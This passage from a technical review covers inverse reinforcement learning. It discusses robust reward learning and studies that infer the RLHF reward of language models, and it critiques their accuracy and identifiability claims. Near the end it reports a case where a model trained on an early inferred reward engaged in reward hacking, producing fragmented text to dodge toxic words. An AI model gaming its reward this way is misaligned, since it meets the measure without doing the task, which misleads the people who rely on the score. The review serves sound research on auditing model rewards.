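Step 2 consists of two convex optimisation problems. Rob-ReL solves each by alternately adjusting the reward and the penalties for violating the feedback. In the three rooms, the difference between doors B and C ranges from −9 to 9, so the answer is 0, which is wrong by at most 9. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by 18.

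Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL with a simulated agent, Alice, who travels along a road and values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. She prefers one policy to another by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit put this difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reports the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary fitting reward could be off by up to 1.64. Since the range includes both signs, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

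The data and computing steps required provably grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, if some reward satisfies every piece of feedback by a margin. That is impossible for an exactly optimal teacher, because no reward can make the teacher's policy better than optimal. The guarantee therefore applies only if the learner allows every demonstrator to be somewhat suboptimal.

### Inferring the rewards of language models

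Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to write text that scores highly under a reward model fitted to human preferences. Several studies try to infer this reward from the text. Their main experiments use a toxicity classifier in place of human preferences, so the researchers know the true reward and can compare the inferred reward with it.

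For each prompt, the researchers typically take one completion from the original model and one from the trained model, and assume the trained model's completion is better. Each pair works like a comparison between trajectories, so new pairs can narrow the feasible set. But the two completions may also differ in length, topic or fluency, and a reward for any of these differences could also fit.

The models' probabilities could in theory reveal much more. RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the original model. By the same derivation as for a teacher with a bonus for randomness, a perfectly trained model would satisfy

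R(completion) = β × log(trained probability / original probability) + a constant for each prompt

With both probabilities, anyone could then calculate the reward of any completion, up to that constant, but real training stops short of this optimum. *IR³* (2026) also argues that such a reward is too closely tied to the policy's probabilities to take apart and inspect, so it fits a separate reward network instead.

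Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used a maximum-margin method to infer a reward for each of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each reward on 1,500 sentences, half of them toxic, and tested it on 500 others. The reward for the smaller model classified 84.15% of the test sentences correctly, and the reward for the larger model classified 88.52% correctly.

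They then used the inferred rewards to train the models again. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the true reward. The second match is weak evidence, because even the true reward had hardly changed the model.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.80, but they scored the same kinds of text quite differently. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily and others mainly rewarded clean ones. Part of this variation may be harmless, since adding a constant turns a penalty for toxic text into a reward for clean text. The researchers regard the variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences,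 but all eight rewards come from a single training run, so they don't represent eight groups of people. The pairs narrowed the set of feasible rewards, and the choice within that set depended on when training stopped.

### Better predictions from a worse reward

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on pairs that the inferred reward misranks or scores almost equally. They require a larger gap between the two scores in these "failures", or give them more weight, and train a separate correction on them. They used four models with 135 to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs for each model family.

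The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model include the STARC distance, which measures how far a reward is from the true reward, disregarding differences in units and constants. AUC is the probability that the reward scores a random clean text above a random toxic one.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
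| Maximum entropy, failures found from small gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The reward that best predicted held-out preferences was farther from the true reward than the reward from either standard method. High agreement with those preferences therefore doesn't show that a method has recovered the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the lowest STARC distance, but in their figures the version with true labels did. Those labels are additional evidence about the reward, so they can narrow the feasible set.

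Patel and colleagues also offer a proof that their method shrinks the feasible set. The method does this only by requiring larger gaps on pairs that the learner already had, and scaling up a reward can meet that requirement. In the three rooms, requiring A to beat both other rooms by at least 5 rules out (1, 0, 0.9) but not (100, 0, 90), which has B and C in the same wrong order. If a penalty limits the size of the weights, the larger gaps affect which reward the method selects, but they add no evidence about the true one. The researchers conclude that the distance to the true reward cannot increase, yet in the table it rises from 0.709 to 0.822.

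The inferred rewards were still useful. Training a model on a failure-aware reward cut its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true one.

### A posterior over a language model's reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies Bayesian IRL to models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Its prior on the weights is a bell curve centred on zero, and it models preferences with the Bradley-Terry rule. It approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight. It divides the preference pairs into five rounds and uses each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

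The inferred reward ordered 75.2% of pairs correctly for the one-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for the eight-billion-parameter one. On a separate helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

Bou and colleagues measure remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior, which falls as the volume of plausible rewards shrinks. On the smaller Llama model, fitting in one round gave −196 and in five rounds −897, with almost the same accuracy (76.0% and 75.2%). They take this as evidence that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable.

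Sequential updating cannot cause the extra shrinkage by itself, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the learner processes the same pairs in one batch or five. The shrinkage must come either from more pairs or from the approximation, which ran for 3,000 steps in every round. The change is also smaller than it looks. If the reward has one weight for each of the model's 2,048 embedding dimensions, the uncertainty about a typical weight fell by about 16%.

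A falling log-determinant can also hide what the learner still doesn't know, the same fault Brown and Niekum found in measuring volume. Thousands of noisy comparisons between A and B would shrink the volume towards zero but teach the learner nothing about C.

The posterior can help show where a reward is unreliable. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the affected completions with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity score. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula. When each feature's coefficient has its own separate bell curve, the variance is a weighted sum of squared features, which is close to a squared distance from the average text.

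Their strongest test was to train a model on the inferred reward. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. The model's completions avoided toxic words but broke into fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. This test is more demanding than checking agreement on held-out pairs, because training pushes the model towards text that neither original model would have written. But it measures behaviour on only one task, so an inferred reward that was wrong about factual accuracy, for instance, could have passed.
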